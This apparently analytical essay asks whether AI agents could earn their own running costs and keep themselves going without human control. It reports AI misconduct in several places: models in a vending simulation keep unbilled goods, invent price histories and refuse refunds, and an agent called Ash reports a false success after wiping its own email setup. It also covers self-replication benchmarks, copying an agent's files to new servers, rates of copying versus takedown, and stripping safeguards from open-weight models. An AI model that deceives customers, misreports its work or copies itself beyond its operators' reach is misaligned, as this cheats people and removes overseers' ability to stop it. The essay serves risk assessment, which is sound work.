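Freelancers can't work like that, because a client normally hires one person, and a freelancer who disappoints five out of six clients soon has bad reviews that deter new ones. The projects that agents pass may also pay less than average. Scale Labs found that early successes were concentrated in a few areas, such as sound effects, logos, report writing and data retrieval. At the median price of $200, Fable 5's expected revenue would be only $32 per attempt.

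An agent could protect its reputation by delivering only its good work, if it could tell which work was good. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. The judge approved 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people approved 6.25 percent. Even if the judge approved every project that people did, an agent relying on it would have dissatisfied about two-thirds of the clients it delivered work to. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A judge that checks only the picture will miss this, and a client may not notice until construction begins.

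The results also suggest how an operator might choose work for an agent. Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Current models can do some work in minutes that takes a person hours, such as digital art or programming, but they still can't transcribe a piece of music. Because what people charge depends partly on how long the work takes them, the most profitable jobs are slow for people and easy for the model. These jobs stay profitable only until competitors with the same model start offering them.

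### Running a shop

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, simulates a vending machine in *Vending-Bench 2* (Andon Labs). A model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as possible without human help. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Suppliers may cheat it or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The run ends early if the model can't pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

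The final balances don't deduct the cost of running the model. The table deducts it, using fees from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Final balance | Model fees for the year | Gain after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

All three would fund themselves easily. GPT-6 Sol earns more than a hundred times what it costs. The open-weight GLM-5.2 finishes with $8,314, so even an agent that doesn't depend on a model provider can run the simulated machine at a profit, before counting its own running costs.

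Some of the profit comes from behaviour that could be expensive outside a simulation. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had never charged it for, and Opus 5.5 invented price histories to get discounts and refused to give customers refunds. In a real business, suppliers can respond to such behaviour by stopping deliveries, and customers can ask their bank to reverse a payment.

Vending-Bench also supplies the customers, and the model never has to make people aware of the machine. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week, so a model that stocks popular drinks at sensible prices will sell some.

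In Project Vend, Anthropic's experiment with real shops, the customers are people. *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, in Futurism, reports that in December 2025 one agent ran a kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's offices and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The trial was partly a stress test, because the journalists set it up with Anthropic's red team, whose job is to make the company's models fail. Ordinary office workers might have been kinder, but a shop that anyone on the internet can message will attract some people who enjoy persuading the agent to give things away.

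Agents running real vending machines also need people to do physical work. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025). The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs to help with ordering and restocking. These fees put a price on human labour that usually goes uncounted.

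The hardest of these tests lets models choose any business and requires them to find real customers. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists fifteen online businesses run by models, including a funeral programme printer, a translation service and a shop called Santa Picked Up. All fifteen had lost money, $2,742 in total or about $183 each on average. Ten had made no sales, and the other five had made twelve sales between them.

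New businesses often lose money at first, so some of these might still recover. Making sales did not mean smaller losses. Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503, the most of any, while Exhibit Volume made none and lost $18. Models from the same companies make thousands of dollars in Vending-Bench, where customers walk past the machine, but almost nothing when they have to attract customers themselves.

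### Identity checks

Wen's argument that permission is the main obstacle has some support. Banks and payment companies have to know who their customers are, and freelance platforms usually want to know whom they are paying. An agent has no legal identity to give them, so the operator often has to open the accounts in his or her own name.

Lending the agent a legal identity requires no technical skill, and nearly every adult has one to lend. But it makes the operator responsible for whatever the agent sells, and probably liable for tax on it. It also limits how many copies one person can run on platforms that allow only one account per person. If a platform later asks for a new document, the agent can't continue until the operator responds.

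Cryptocurrency removes part of this dependence. Whoever has a wallet's secret key controls the money in it, so an agent can hold funds without a bank. Qu and colleagues note that some cloud services and some model providers, such as OpenRouter, accept cryptocurrency, so an agent can also use it to pay its main bills.

A payment standard called x402 builds the payment into an ordinary web request. An agent asks a server for something, such as data, and the server replies with a price. The agent sends the request again with a signed authorisation to pay. A company known as a facilitator checks the authorisation and records the payment on a blockchain. The research firm Chainalysis says this avoids account sign-ups, API keys and human approval, as Crowdfund Insider reports in *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*.

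The agent still depends on companies. Almost all x402 payments use USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) points out that a USDC payment on Coinbase's network relies on two trusted third parties, the currency's issuer and Coinbase. This dependence is real, though TFTC favours Bitcoin and so has a reason to stress it.

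Cryptocurrency also helps an agent more with spending than with earning, because most people who might buy a translation or a funeral programme expect to pay by card. Accepting cards requires an account in somebody's name. An agent can avoid the identity check by accepting only cryptocurrency, but it then loses most of these customers.

### How much agents buy from one another

An agent could avoid human customers by selling to other agents, and supporters of x402 often cite its hundreds of millions of payments as a sign that such a market exists. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a study by the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, counted 198.9 million payments since May 2025. They totaled about $52.7 million, an average of about 26 cents each.

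The number of payments is easy to inflate. The facilitator pays the blockchain fee, so someone can send money back and forth between their own wallets at almost no cost. Hodge removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.62 million, about half the total. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* makes its own adjustments and arrives at about $15.0 million.

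Most of what remained probably didn't come from AI agents either, because a simple script that buys the same data every hour leaves the same record as an agent. Hodge used two tests to estimate the agents' share. The loose one counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The strict one also required activity over several months, and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. By these tests, agents accounted for 0.6 to 7.5 percent of the screened total, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. Hodge acknowledges that these estimates may be too low, since an agent that keeps buying one service at one price looks like a script.

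Hodge estimates that agents spend about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402. An agent on OpenLife's budget costs $450 a month, so that spending could support 11 to 24 such agents if they received all of it. Under the loose test, it could support a few hundred. These figures leave out what agents buy by card or through ordinary accounts, which may be far more. But they are evidence against Wen's view, because x402 removes much of the need for permission and agents still spend very little through it.

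### Whether customers are the scarce thing

The comparison between Vending-Bench and Make Me a Million-Bench suggests that a lack of customers holds agents back more than a lack of engineering skill. The individual cases mostly support this. Earendel could build products and a website, and its sales rose sharply after its owner found it an audience. Sami could write software but had nobody to sell it to.

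The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence against the view that finding customers is the main obstacle. Agents in the index start with a client, a price and a complete brief, and the best one still fails about five projects in six. An agent that sold architecture or animation would owe more refunds if it found more customers. Finding customers becomes the main obstacle only for work that agents can already do well.

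People can often do that work themselves with a chatbot instead of paying an agent. Early in 2026, Upwork's management told investors that AI was reducing client activity on contracts worth $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Much of the work represented by the Remote Labor Index falls in this range, since its median project cost $200. The data firm Vollna examined more than 2.2 million Upwork listings from 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 main categories, including 32 percent in writing and 20 percent in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level listings fell another 29.3 percent.

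Huxiu reports that the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 percent in a year, while average income per contract fell by 13 percent.

An agent new to this market has no credentials, but it can compete by charging very little. Siddiq and Zhang of UCLA studied 49,610 Upwork freelancers and more than two million contracts from 2021 to early 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that in the fields most exposed to AI, profiles, education, work history and ratings became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who got hired. The hourly rate became more useful, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. The change is modest, though, and clients who choose on price will leave as soon as somebody undercuts the agent.

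Engineering skill helps an agent break even mainly by lowering its costs. A good engineer can cut wasted model calls, catch failures early and pick a cheaper model that does nearly as well, as GPT-6 Sol does at an eighth of Astra's cost. An engineer would also be faster at patching together tools that weren't built for agents, which Earendel's owner found to be the hardest part. These savings matter a great deal to an agent that earns $10 a day, but they can't make one that earns 63 cents a day profitable. Sami would have lost money even if it had run on a home computer for about $2 a day in electricity.

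An operator who knows a trade may be better placed to make an agent profitable than one who knows software. Nine customers each paying $50 a month, a small income by the standards of human business, would cover an agent on OpenLife's budget. A bookkeeper may know nine small firms that would pay for someone to chase their unpaid invoices, a need that an engineer may not know exists. Qu and colleagues similarly argue that an agent only has to be profitable in one narrow field, not good at business in general. Fraud would change these sums, because an agent that deceives its customers can take their money without doing work worth paying for.

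However, if the bookkeeper already had the nine customers, the agent may be earning money that the bookkeeper would have earned anyway. It still meets the break-even condition because the payments cover its costs. But a stranger who starts an identical agent from a package of the same software, prompts and price list will get nothing, because the package can't include the customers.

Some customers will also leave. If one in twenty leaves each month, an agent that starts with twelve will have fewer than nine after about six months. It then has to find new customers itself, cut its costs, or wait for its operator to come back and sell.

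## How much of the technical work the AI can do itself

An agent with steady customers still breaks down sometimes. Most repairs are at rung 3 of the skill ladder, which covers running a server and diagnosing faults. Perhaps 3 to 10 percent of adults can do this work, but AI models can do much of it too. If an agent could make all its own repairs, its operator might not need any engineering skill.

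This is the substitution argument. It has four premises:

1. Once an agent is running, the remaining work is digital.
2. Current agents can do that work.
3. A novice can direct an agent and notice when it fails.
4. The models will agree to do the work.

If all four are true, an operator needs no engineering skill.

A novice's ability to direct the AI matters most before launch, when the novice can have a coding agent set everything up and then check the result. After launch, a self-sustaining agent has to find and fix its own faults.

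### The repairs an agent needs

The table lists common kinds of trouble and the rung a person would need to deal with each by hand. The ratings are judgements.

| Trouble | What the repair involves | Rung | What might stop the agent from doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool breaks, perhaps because a website has changed | Reading the error, then changing a setting or some code | 3 or 4 | Usually nothing, if there is an error message |
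| An update causes problems | Finding the cause and going back to the old version | 3 | The update may have disabled the agent |
| A payment lapses | Adding money or entering new card details | 1 | The card belongs to a person |
| A platform closes an account | Appealing, or signing up somewhere else | 1 or 2 | Phone checks, CAPTCHAs and identity documents |
| The server disappears | Renting another, restoring the files and resuming work | 3 by hand, 5 to make it automatic | The agent is no longer running |
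| The agent keeps working but delivers bad work | Comparing the work with what customers ordered, then finding the cause | 1 to notice, 3 to fix | Nothing reports an error |
| A home computer fails | Replacing a part or the whole machine | 2 or 3 | The agent has no hands |

Most of this work is digital. The main exceptions are repairing hardware and proving identity. An agent may therefore be able to do the rung 3 work and still need a person for some of the rung 1 work, as the OpenLife agents did when they needed accounts. An operator can avoid some of these interruptions by paying for services in advance.

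Current models can probably handle most ordinary faults. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports how well models did on software tasks that would take an expert at least an hour. The best models almost never completed these tasks in late 2023, but by mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40 percent of the time. Models have improved a lot since then, and an expert can often fix a broken script or restart a crashed program in well under an hour.

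Losing the server is harder to recover from, because the agent that would do the repair has stopped. Something outside the agent has to detect the failure and restart the agent, and somebody has to set this up beforehand. An AI can help with the setup, but a novice may not know to ask for this.

### Tests of moving to a new machine

The UK AI Security Institute also measures whether models could copy themselves to other computers, using a benchmark of 20 tests called RepliBench. The institute tracks 11 of the tests over time, in four families: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new computers, and staying on them. The tests include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud company.

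The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on these 11 tests. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them.

RepliBench uses simplified versions of these tasks, and the institute thought the models it had tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A model would have to complete several steps without being detected. If it had a 60 percent chance of succeeding at each of four steps, and any failure ended the attempt, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. Retrying would improve those odds.

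A launched agent has an easier start than the models in these tests, because its operator can provide the first machine, some money and any accounts that require identification. It also doesn't have to hide if nobody is trying to remove it. But it still has to move to a new machine and stay there, and the models did worst at those steps.

*SOCK* (2025) describes another benchmark, which scores models on how well they copy themselves and how well they persist. Eight leading models succeeded on 65 percent of model-task combinations, but none got beyond level 2 for either copying or persistence. Efficiency affected the results more than raw ability did, which matters for a self-funding agent because it pays for every wasted step.

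In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". They found only two suitable studies, one supporting the claim that AI can replicate autonomously and one against it. Neither showed an AI replicating without help for a sustained period while overcoming realistic obstacles, such as finding resources and avoiding detection.

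That rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that an AI could do it. Uuk and colleagues stopped looking for studies in August 2025. The study they counted against replication was the original RepliBench paper from April of that year, and they did not assess the later scores above 60 percent. They also note that some of the missing evidence may never exist, because responsible researchers won't release a replicating agent onto the internet.

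In May 2026, Palisade Research showed that models could break into a chain of deliberately vulnerable machines and copy their own weights onto them, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. A launched agent doesn't need to do this if it can rent a server.

### Copying an agent without copying a model

An agent that uses a hosted model can leave the model where it is and copy only its own files. In March 2026, eggsyntax argued in *Personality Self-Replicators* that this makes agents far easier to copy than models. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 KB of text, and the rest of the program is free to download. To copy itself, the agent has to send those files to another machine, start OpenClaw there and pay for the model it uses. In eggsyntax's view, the technical steps are well within current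 models' abilities.

An agent's files, including its history and notes, might take up only 1 MB. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1 TB. At 10 megabits a second, a home connection would upload the agent's files in about a second and the model in about nine days.

The two kinds of copying also differ in other ways:

| | Copying only the agent's files | Copying a closed model too |
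|---|---|---|
| Getting the files | The agent already has them | Someone has to steal the weights from the company |
| Machine needed | A cheap server | Usually several data-centre GPUs |
| Who can still cut off the model | Its provider | No model provider |

*Personality Self-Replicators* acknowledges that RepliBench includes the easier version of self-replication, labeled "API only". An agent that copies itself this way does not need to obtain model weights.

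An agent built on an open-weight model can instead download the same weights again from a public website, so it doesn't have to steal anything or upload a terabyte. But it then needs a machine powerful enough to run the model.

The 50 KB also leaves out much of what an agent needs to earn money, including its passwords, the keys to its wallet, its customer records and its accounts on other websites. eggsyntax gives the example of Alice, who tells her agent to copy itself to a cloud company. The agent can do this with her login while she sleeps because Alice already has an account and pays the bill. If her agent sold translations, the copy would also need access to the orders, and the two agents would have to avoid answering the same customer twice.

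Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d’un agent IA OpenClaw* reports that an agent called Molty21 set up a second agent, AuTomek, using a Bitcoin wallet to rent a server and buy model credit for it. Roland Bewick, who was behind the project, announced on 11 February 2026, the month before eggsyntax's post, that Molty21 had done this without human intervention. The company that sold the credit called it the first documented case of an agent buying credit from it autonomously.

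All the sources for this story had something to sell. Bewick's announcement named the wallet's maker, Alby. AuTomek began working on Alby's marketing, and Cryptoast based its article on a post AuTomek had written for Alby. The credit company's statement provides some confirmation, but the company also gained from the publicity.

The claim is still believable, since renting a server and installing OpenClaw are routine tasks. But people had given Molty21 a wallet with money in it, and the article doesn't report how many attempts Molty21 needed or how long AuTomek kept running. The case also involves one agent creating another with a different job, which is easier than replacing a failed agent and resuming its work.

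### Why lasting a year is harder than finishing a task

An agent can be good at individual repairs and still not last long. Suppose it has a 99 percent chance of getting through any given day without a fault that stops it permanently. Its chance of lasting 30 days is 0.99 to the 30th power, or about 74 percent. Its chance of lasting a year is under 3 percent, and half of such agents would have stopped after 69 days.

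| Chance of surviving each day | Chance of lasting 30 days | Chance of lasting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 74% | 2.6% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 69% |

Small differences in how often repairs succeed have a large effect on how long an agent keeps running. If something serious breaks on one day in ten and the agent fixes nine out of ten such faults, it has a 1 percent chance each day of stopping for good. If it fixes 99 out of 100, the daily risk falls to 0.1 percent, and its chance of lasting a year rises from under 3 percent to 69 percent. These two agents would be hard to tell apart on an ordinary benchmark with a few dozen tasks.

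Short trials also can't show very well whether an agent can sustain itself for long. One test proposed in *Personality Self-Replicators* is whether an agent can keep itself running on a new host for about a week. An agent with a 99 percent chance of surviving each day would pass that test 93 percent of the time, but would almost certainly fail within a year. The OpenLife agents ran for about twelve weeks, but people repaired them during that time.

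The arithmetic assumes the risk is the same every day, which is unlikely. It might fall after the first week if the operator stays long enough to fix early faults. But it might also rise, because agents rely on their own earlier output and, as Qu and colleagues point out, a small mistake can affect everything that follows. An agent that edits its own instructions or code to fix one problem may also break something that used to work. The researchers consider reliable self-modification an unsolved problem.

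Occasional checks by a person make a big difference, because a fault that would otherwise have been permanent costs only a few days' income. Checking once a week may be enough for an assistant that sorts email.

A good engineer improves an unattended agent's chances of continuing to run mainly by making fewer faults fatal, for example by running a second copy. Suppose each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of failing on any day, and if one fails, the other always replaces it by the next day. Both fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days, so the pair has about a 96 percent chance of lasting a year.

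Running two copies only works if they fail independently. If they share a model, wallet and instructions, an empty wallet or a bad update stops both at once. Avoiding shared weaknesses is part of rung 5 work, and an operator who doesn't know that two copies can fail together is unlikely to ask an AI to prevent it.

### When copies outpace removals

If other people are removing an agent's copies, its survival depends on how fast it can make new ones. Qu and colleagues write the condition as

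λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The left side is the rate at which new working copies start, and the right side is the rate at which copies are shut down. Under this condition, a family of related agents survives, though any single copy can be lost.

If each copy starts a new one every 20 days on average and lasts 25 days on average, the condition holds. Each copy produces an average of 1.25 new copies in its lifetime, and the expected number of copies doubles about every 69 days. If each copy instead started a new one every 25 days and lasted 20 days, the expected number would halve about every 69 days.

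A family can die out even when the condition holds, because the condition is about averages. In the standard mathematical model, the chance that a family eventually dies out is the rate of removal divided by the rate of copying, raised to the power of the number of copies at the start. In this example, that chance is 80 percent for a family that starts with one copy and about 11 percent for one that starts with ten.

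An agent also needs money to keep its copies running. Ten copies cost $150 a day on the OpenLife budget, and if they share one small market, each new copy mostly adds costs rather than income. An agent may therefore be able to copy itself cheaply but not afford to run the copies, which stop when their money runs out.

Many copies can also be removed at once, which average removal rates don't describe. eggsyntax lists several ways to stop such agents: hosting companies can shut down their servers, model providers can refuse to serve them, payment companies can cut off their money, and technical flaws may allow somebody to disable them. If every copy uses the same model provider, that company can stop them all with one decision, even if they run on separate hosts.

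### Two weeks of running without a break

The best detailed record of agents in continuous operation is *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues. In February 2026, they ran six OpenClaw agents around the clock while twenty researchers tried for two weeks to make them fail. Two agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could install programs, run commands and change its own instructions.

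Agents reported some of their worst failures as successes. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so after asking for approval it wiped its own email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the online mailbox. Ash couldn't use email again until its owner reinstalled the software. If an agent running a business unattended did this, it would stop receiving its customers' emails.

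Ash also started two background programs with no stopping condition when a researcher asked it to keep checking a file, and it announced that the setup was complete. When asked about doing the same for ten files, it correctly explained that this would waste resources and be hard to stop, but it left the two programs running. Leftover programs like these can slow a server down or fill its disk, and an agent might accumulate many of them over several months.

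Ordinary office work also needed human attention. An agent told to check its email and reply when appropriate answered the same messages repeatedly, because nobody had told it to keep track of its replies. Shapira and colleagues refined the instruction over several days. Before an OpenClaw update on 10 February, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and a person usually had to notice and restart them. The agents also needed a lot of human help to set up their email accounts.

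The agents sometimes sensibly ended tasks on their own. One agent, Ash, once watched its files for about three minutes, found that they had stopped changing and ended the task. When researchers had two agents answer each other's messages, the agents talked for about an hour and then shut the exchange down.

The study can't show how often such failures happen, because Shapira and colleagues were only looking for weaknesses. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent, though an agent that sells to the public can't follow that advice. Both the models and the framework have improved since February.

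The failures also show a limit of benchmarks like RepliBench, in which the testers check whether the task succeeded. In ordinary operation the agent has to check its own work. Ash reported success when it had failed, and an agent that wrongly believes it has fixed a fault won't keep trying to repair it.

### What novices can build and check

People with no programming experience can now get working software from an AI. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a primary-school teacher who built an app for managing school trips. She wrote down what it should do, had Google's AI tool build it, tested it and got the mistakes corrected. The tool made significant errors, but she got the app she needed without expert help.

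She had more experience than a typical novice. She was already skilled with other apps and had just completed a course on Google's AI tools, where she used them to make more than 20 other things. She is also the paper's second author. Still, her case shows that someone well below rung 4 can direct an AI through a whole software project.

*Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) similarly concludes that non-developers can get a satisfactory database app of medium complexity, even if they don't write to the AI in English, but only if they test it thoroughly. The tool reported at every step that it had verified its code, but it made mistakes, some very basic, so a novice who trusted those reports would have stopped testing too early.

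AI coding systems make errors often enough that their work needs to be checked. *FlowCheck* (2026) reports an experiment in which three of these systems each built four small web apps, including a shop and an image gallery. The AI built each app in the first of four stages and added or changed things in the rest. The researchers compared the results with expectations they had written beforehand and found 23 distinct failures, an average of about two per app.

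A novice can do this kind of check in a field they know. The teacher knows what a list of pupils for a school trip should contain, even if she knows nothing about databases. She is less likely to notice that the app has no backup, or that a stranger could read the list. For an unattended agent, these hidden faults matter most, because nobody will be watching when they cause trouble.

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026), the largest comparison of novices and experts here, surveyed 162 people who build software by describing it to an AI: 54 non-developers, 54 novice developers and 54 professionals. The three groups had similar opinions of the code, and non-developers were as aware as professionals that AI-written code can look right and still be wrong.

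About 45 percent of the professionals said they always check the AI's code before using it, and the only people who said they never do were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to get confused when something went wrong and to keep asking the AI for a new version instead of finding the fault themselves.

But non-developers were about as likely as professionals to ask the AI for tests or checks. This supports the substitution argument, because a person who can't read code can still run a test and see whether it passes, though they would have to trust that the AI tested the right things. The answers are self-reported, and people may overstate how much they check.

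Asking the AI to try again sometimes fails badly. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a case of a person pasting 31 error messages in a row back into the AI. It concludes that, as of 2025, non-professionals would probably struggle to produce complex software this way. The teacher's success a year later suggests that this has become easier, although her app was probably simpler than the software the paper refers to.

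Published accounts of building software with AI are mostly positive. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of such accounts, found that 64 percent described quick success and 11 percent described a breakdown or an abandoned project. But people are more likely to write about an app that works than one they gave up on, and few accounts written on the day an app first works will mention faults that appear later.

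All these studies are about building apps, and none follows a novice who leaves an agent running for months. They suggest that a motivated novice can direct an AI well enough to set up an agent, and can judge its work in a field the novice already knows. They are much weaker evidence that the same person would find hidden faults in the setup before leaving the agent to run unattended.

A second AI might do the checking instead. It would probably catch many faults, since a stopped program or an unpaid bill is easy to detect. It is less reliable at judging the quality of the agent's work, as the Center for AI Safety found with its automated judge of freelance projects.

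### Models that refuse or ask permission

Even a model that can run an agent unattended might not cooperate. A common objection to eggsyntax's argument is that the leading models refuse harmful tasks and keep stopping to ask permission even for ordinary ones. Anyone who set up an agent on such a model to spread itself by dishonest means would soon run into refusals, and even the operator of an honest business would have to deal with the requests for permission.

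Models would probably refuse few of the repairs in the table. They have no reason to object to restarting a program, paying a bill or renting a server, which companies ask them to do every day. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* complied too readily. They did most of what strangers asked if it didn't look harmful, and one gave a list of 124 email records to a researcher who was not its owner.

Asking for permission is a bigger obstacle for an agent that works alone. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely used OpenClaw's features for acting on their own initiative and instead asked their owners for detailed instructions. One of them, Ash, did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously. An agent that waits for an answer from an operator who has left has stopped working, just as if it had crashed.

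The usual reply is that an operator can choose an open-weight model and alter it. The UK AI Security Institute says people can remove safeguards from openly released models quickly and cheaply, and that developers struggle to prevent this. The best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by only months, so those released in late 2026 probably match the general capability of the closed models people used for their agents when eggsyntax was writing.

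Removing a model's safeguards may make it refuse less often without making it more independent. Ash ran on an open-weight model and still kept asking for instructions. Clearer standing instructions might help, and so might further training on long tasks without a user. Few operators could do that training themselves, but they could download a model someone else had trained.

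## How many people could run one

An operator may only need to be on rung 2 of the skill ladder, following written instructions, if AI models can do most of the agent's upkeep. Otherwise, the operator may have to be on rung 4, writing and maintaining software. Roughly ten times as many people are on rung 2 or above as on rung 4 or above. But an operator also needs money, a reason to launch an agent that nobody controls, and an agent that doesn't fail, so the tenfold difference in the number of people with enough skill may matter less than it seems to.

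### An estimate in steps

The table starts with the roughly one billion people aged 16 to 74 in OECD countries. Each step removes the people who lack something needed to run an agent, over one year.

| Step | Share who pass | Basis | Left if rung 2 is enough | Left if rung 4 is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the skill | 40% on rung 2 or above, 3% on rung 4 or above | Inferred from the skill ladder | 400 million | 30 million |
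| Have the hardware and money | 25% | Guess | 100 million | 7.5 million |
| Want an agent beyond their control, and launch one | 1 in 100,000 | Guess | 1,000 | 75 |
| Have an agent that lasts a year on its own income | 1 in 100 | Guess | 10 | 0.75 |

The money step counts people who could afford to support an agent until it earns. Running one for a hundred days on the OpenLife budget of $15 a day costs $1,500. Some people could spend less because they already own a good gaming computer, and others could find $1,500 only by giving up something more important.

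In the last step, an agent has to find a profitable business and then avoid any fault that would stop it for good. If one agent in twenty finds such a business, and one in five of those survives the year, then one in a hundred lasts the year. The evidence allows very different figures. All fifteen businesses in Andon Labs' test with real customers lost money, but fifteen failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 18 percent. The chance of surviving a year is just as uncertain because it depends heavily on daily reliability.

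The share for the last step is the same in both columns because of an assumption that AI does the upkeep at rung 2 as well as a programmer would. If it doesn't, fewer rung 2 agents would last, and the two results would be closer together.

Adding China, India and the rest of the world would raise every number in the table but change the ratio between the columns much less.

### Who would want an agent beyond their control

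Most people who start an agent want it to work for them, so they have little reason to give up control. But profit can motivate them to make it partly independent. Qu and colleagues point out that account suspensions and policy changes are among the main risks an agent faces, so a developer can earn more from one that doesn't depend on any single platform. The owner can still control such an agent.

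A developer's control over an agent's copies, and profit from them, depend largely on who holds the wallet. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which all copies share a wallet set up by the developer, who can hinder them by withdrawing the money. Alternatively, each copy can have a private wallet and pay the developer part of its surplus, like a tax. If each copy keeps everything it earns, the developer gives up both control and profit.

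Someone who gives up both needs another motive. Qu and colleagues suggest curiosity, ideology and malice, and compare such launches to Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the GNU software project, which began as experiments rather than businesses. They doubt that legal risk would deter such people as long as launching an agent is cheap.

Nobody seems to have measured how common such people are, but at least one appeared almost as soon as agent frameworks did. In April 2023 an anonymous user used Auto-GPT, an early open-source framework that called OpenAI's models in a loop, to set up an agent called ChaosGPT. The user gave it five goals, including destroying humanity and attaining immortality, and let it run without approving each step.

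ChaosGPT searched the web for destructive weapons, read about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb, and posted about it on Twitter. It also tried to recruit another AI agent, which refused to help. Twitter later suspended its account. ChaosGPT gained some followers and a lot of press coverage but did no known damage.

ChaosGPT was never self-sustaining. It had no income, and OpenAI or its operator could have stopped it at any time. It was probably a joke or a stunt. It is therefore weak evidence of what self-sustaining agents can do, but it shows that someone will give an agent a destructive goal if doing so is easy.

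It also gives a very rough idea of how many people might. If 100,000 people had tried Auto-GPT by then, which is a guess, one launch is a rate of one in 100,000. With only one case, the true rate could be several times higher or dozens of times lower. The case is also famous because it happened, which biases the estimate upwards, while any unpublicised launches would bias it downwards. Far fewer people would go to the trouble of building an agent they could not stop.

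### Which step drives the result

The next table gives a range for each step. The ranges for skill come from the skill ladder, and the others are guesses.

| Step | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill, if rung 2 is enough | 30% | 60% | 2 |
| Skill, if rung 4 is needed | 2% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Hardware and money | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Wanting and launching | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
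| Lasting a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |

If rung 2 is enough, the low figures together give 0.003 lasting agents a year and the high figures give 3,000. This millionfold range makes the estimate useless as a forecast, but the estimate can help show where the uncertainty comes from. A perfect survey of computer skills would narrow the range by a factor of two, while good data on how long agents last would narrow it by a factor of a thousand.

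The central result changes by a factor of about 13 depending on whether an operator needs rung 2 or rung 4. That is a larger effect than uncertainty about money has, but a much smaller one than uncertainty about motive or how long agents last.

### How many people already run agents

Counts of people who have started an agent are more reliable than population shares, but the numbers people usually quote for OpenClaw are not counts of operators.

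TechCentral.ie reported early in 2026 that OpenClaw had 200,000 stars and 35,000 forks on GitHub. By March it had 51,000 forks, according to *Personality Self-Replicators*. Anyone can star a project without installing it. A fork is a separate copy of the code, usually made by a developer who wants to change it, and many forks are never run.

Download counts also overstate the number of operators, because they include updates, and companies' automated testing systems may download the program many times a day. OpenClaw's peak of 1.5 million downloads a week could therefore have come from far fewer people.

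The number of registered agents can be an even more misleading measure of how many people run them. Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million users by February 2026, according to *AI agents*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST). But one person can register any number of agents. When the security company Wiz found the forum's database open to the internet, it counted only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents.

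Some products sold as agents may not be agents. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous On-Chain Trading* describes a survey of more than 1,900 cryptocurrency projects. Most of the AI agent platforms showed no clear evidence that their agents traded on their own, although the platforms' tokens had a combined value of over $3 billion.

The number of installations visible from the internet is closer to a count of running agents. *ASTELD* cites a figure of about 500,000 in late March. That figure includes servers their owners had forgotten and counts a person with three servers three times, but it leaves out most agents on home computers. Tencent Cloud's 100,000 OpenClaw users in early March are a better count of people, but only for one company's servers.

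Probably 200,000 to 2 million people run an agent on OpenClaw or something similar. This is a guess, and it excludes the many more who use fully hosted products. That number is far below the estimated 100 million who could run an agent if rung 2 is enough, because most of them don't want to.

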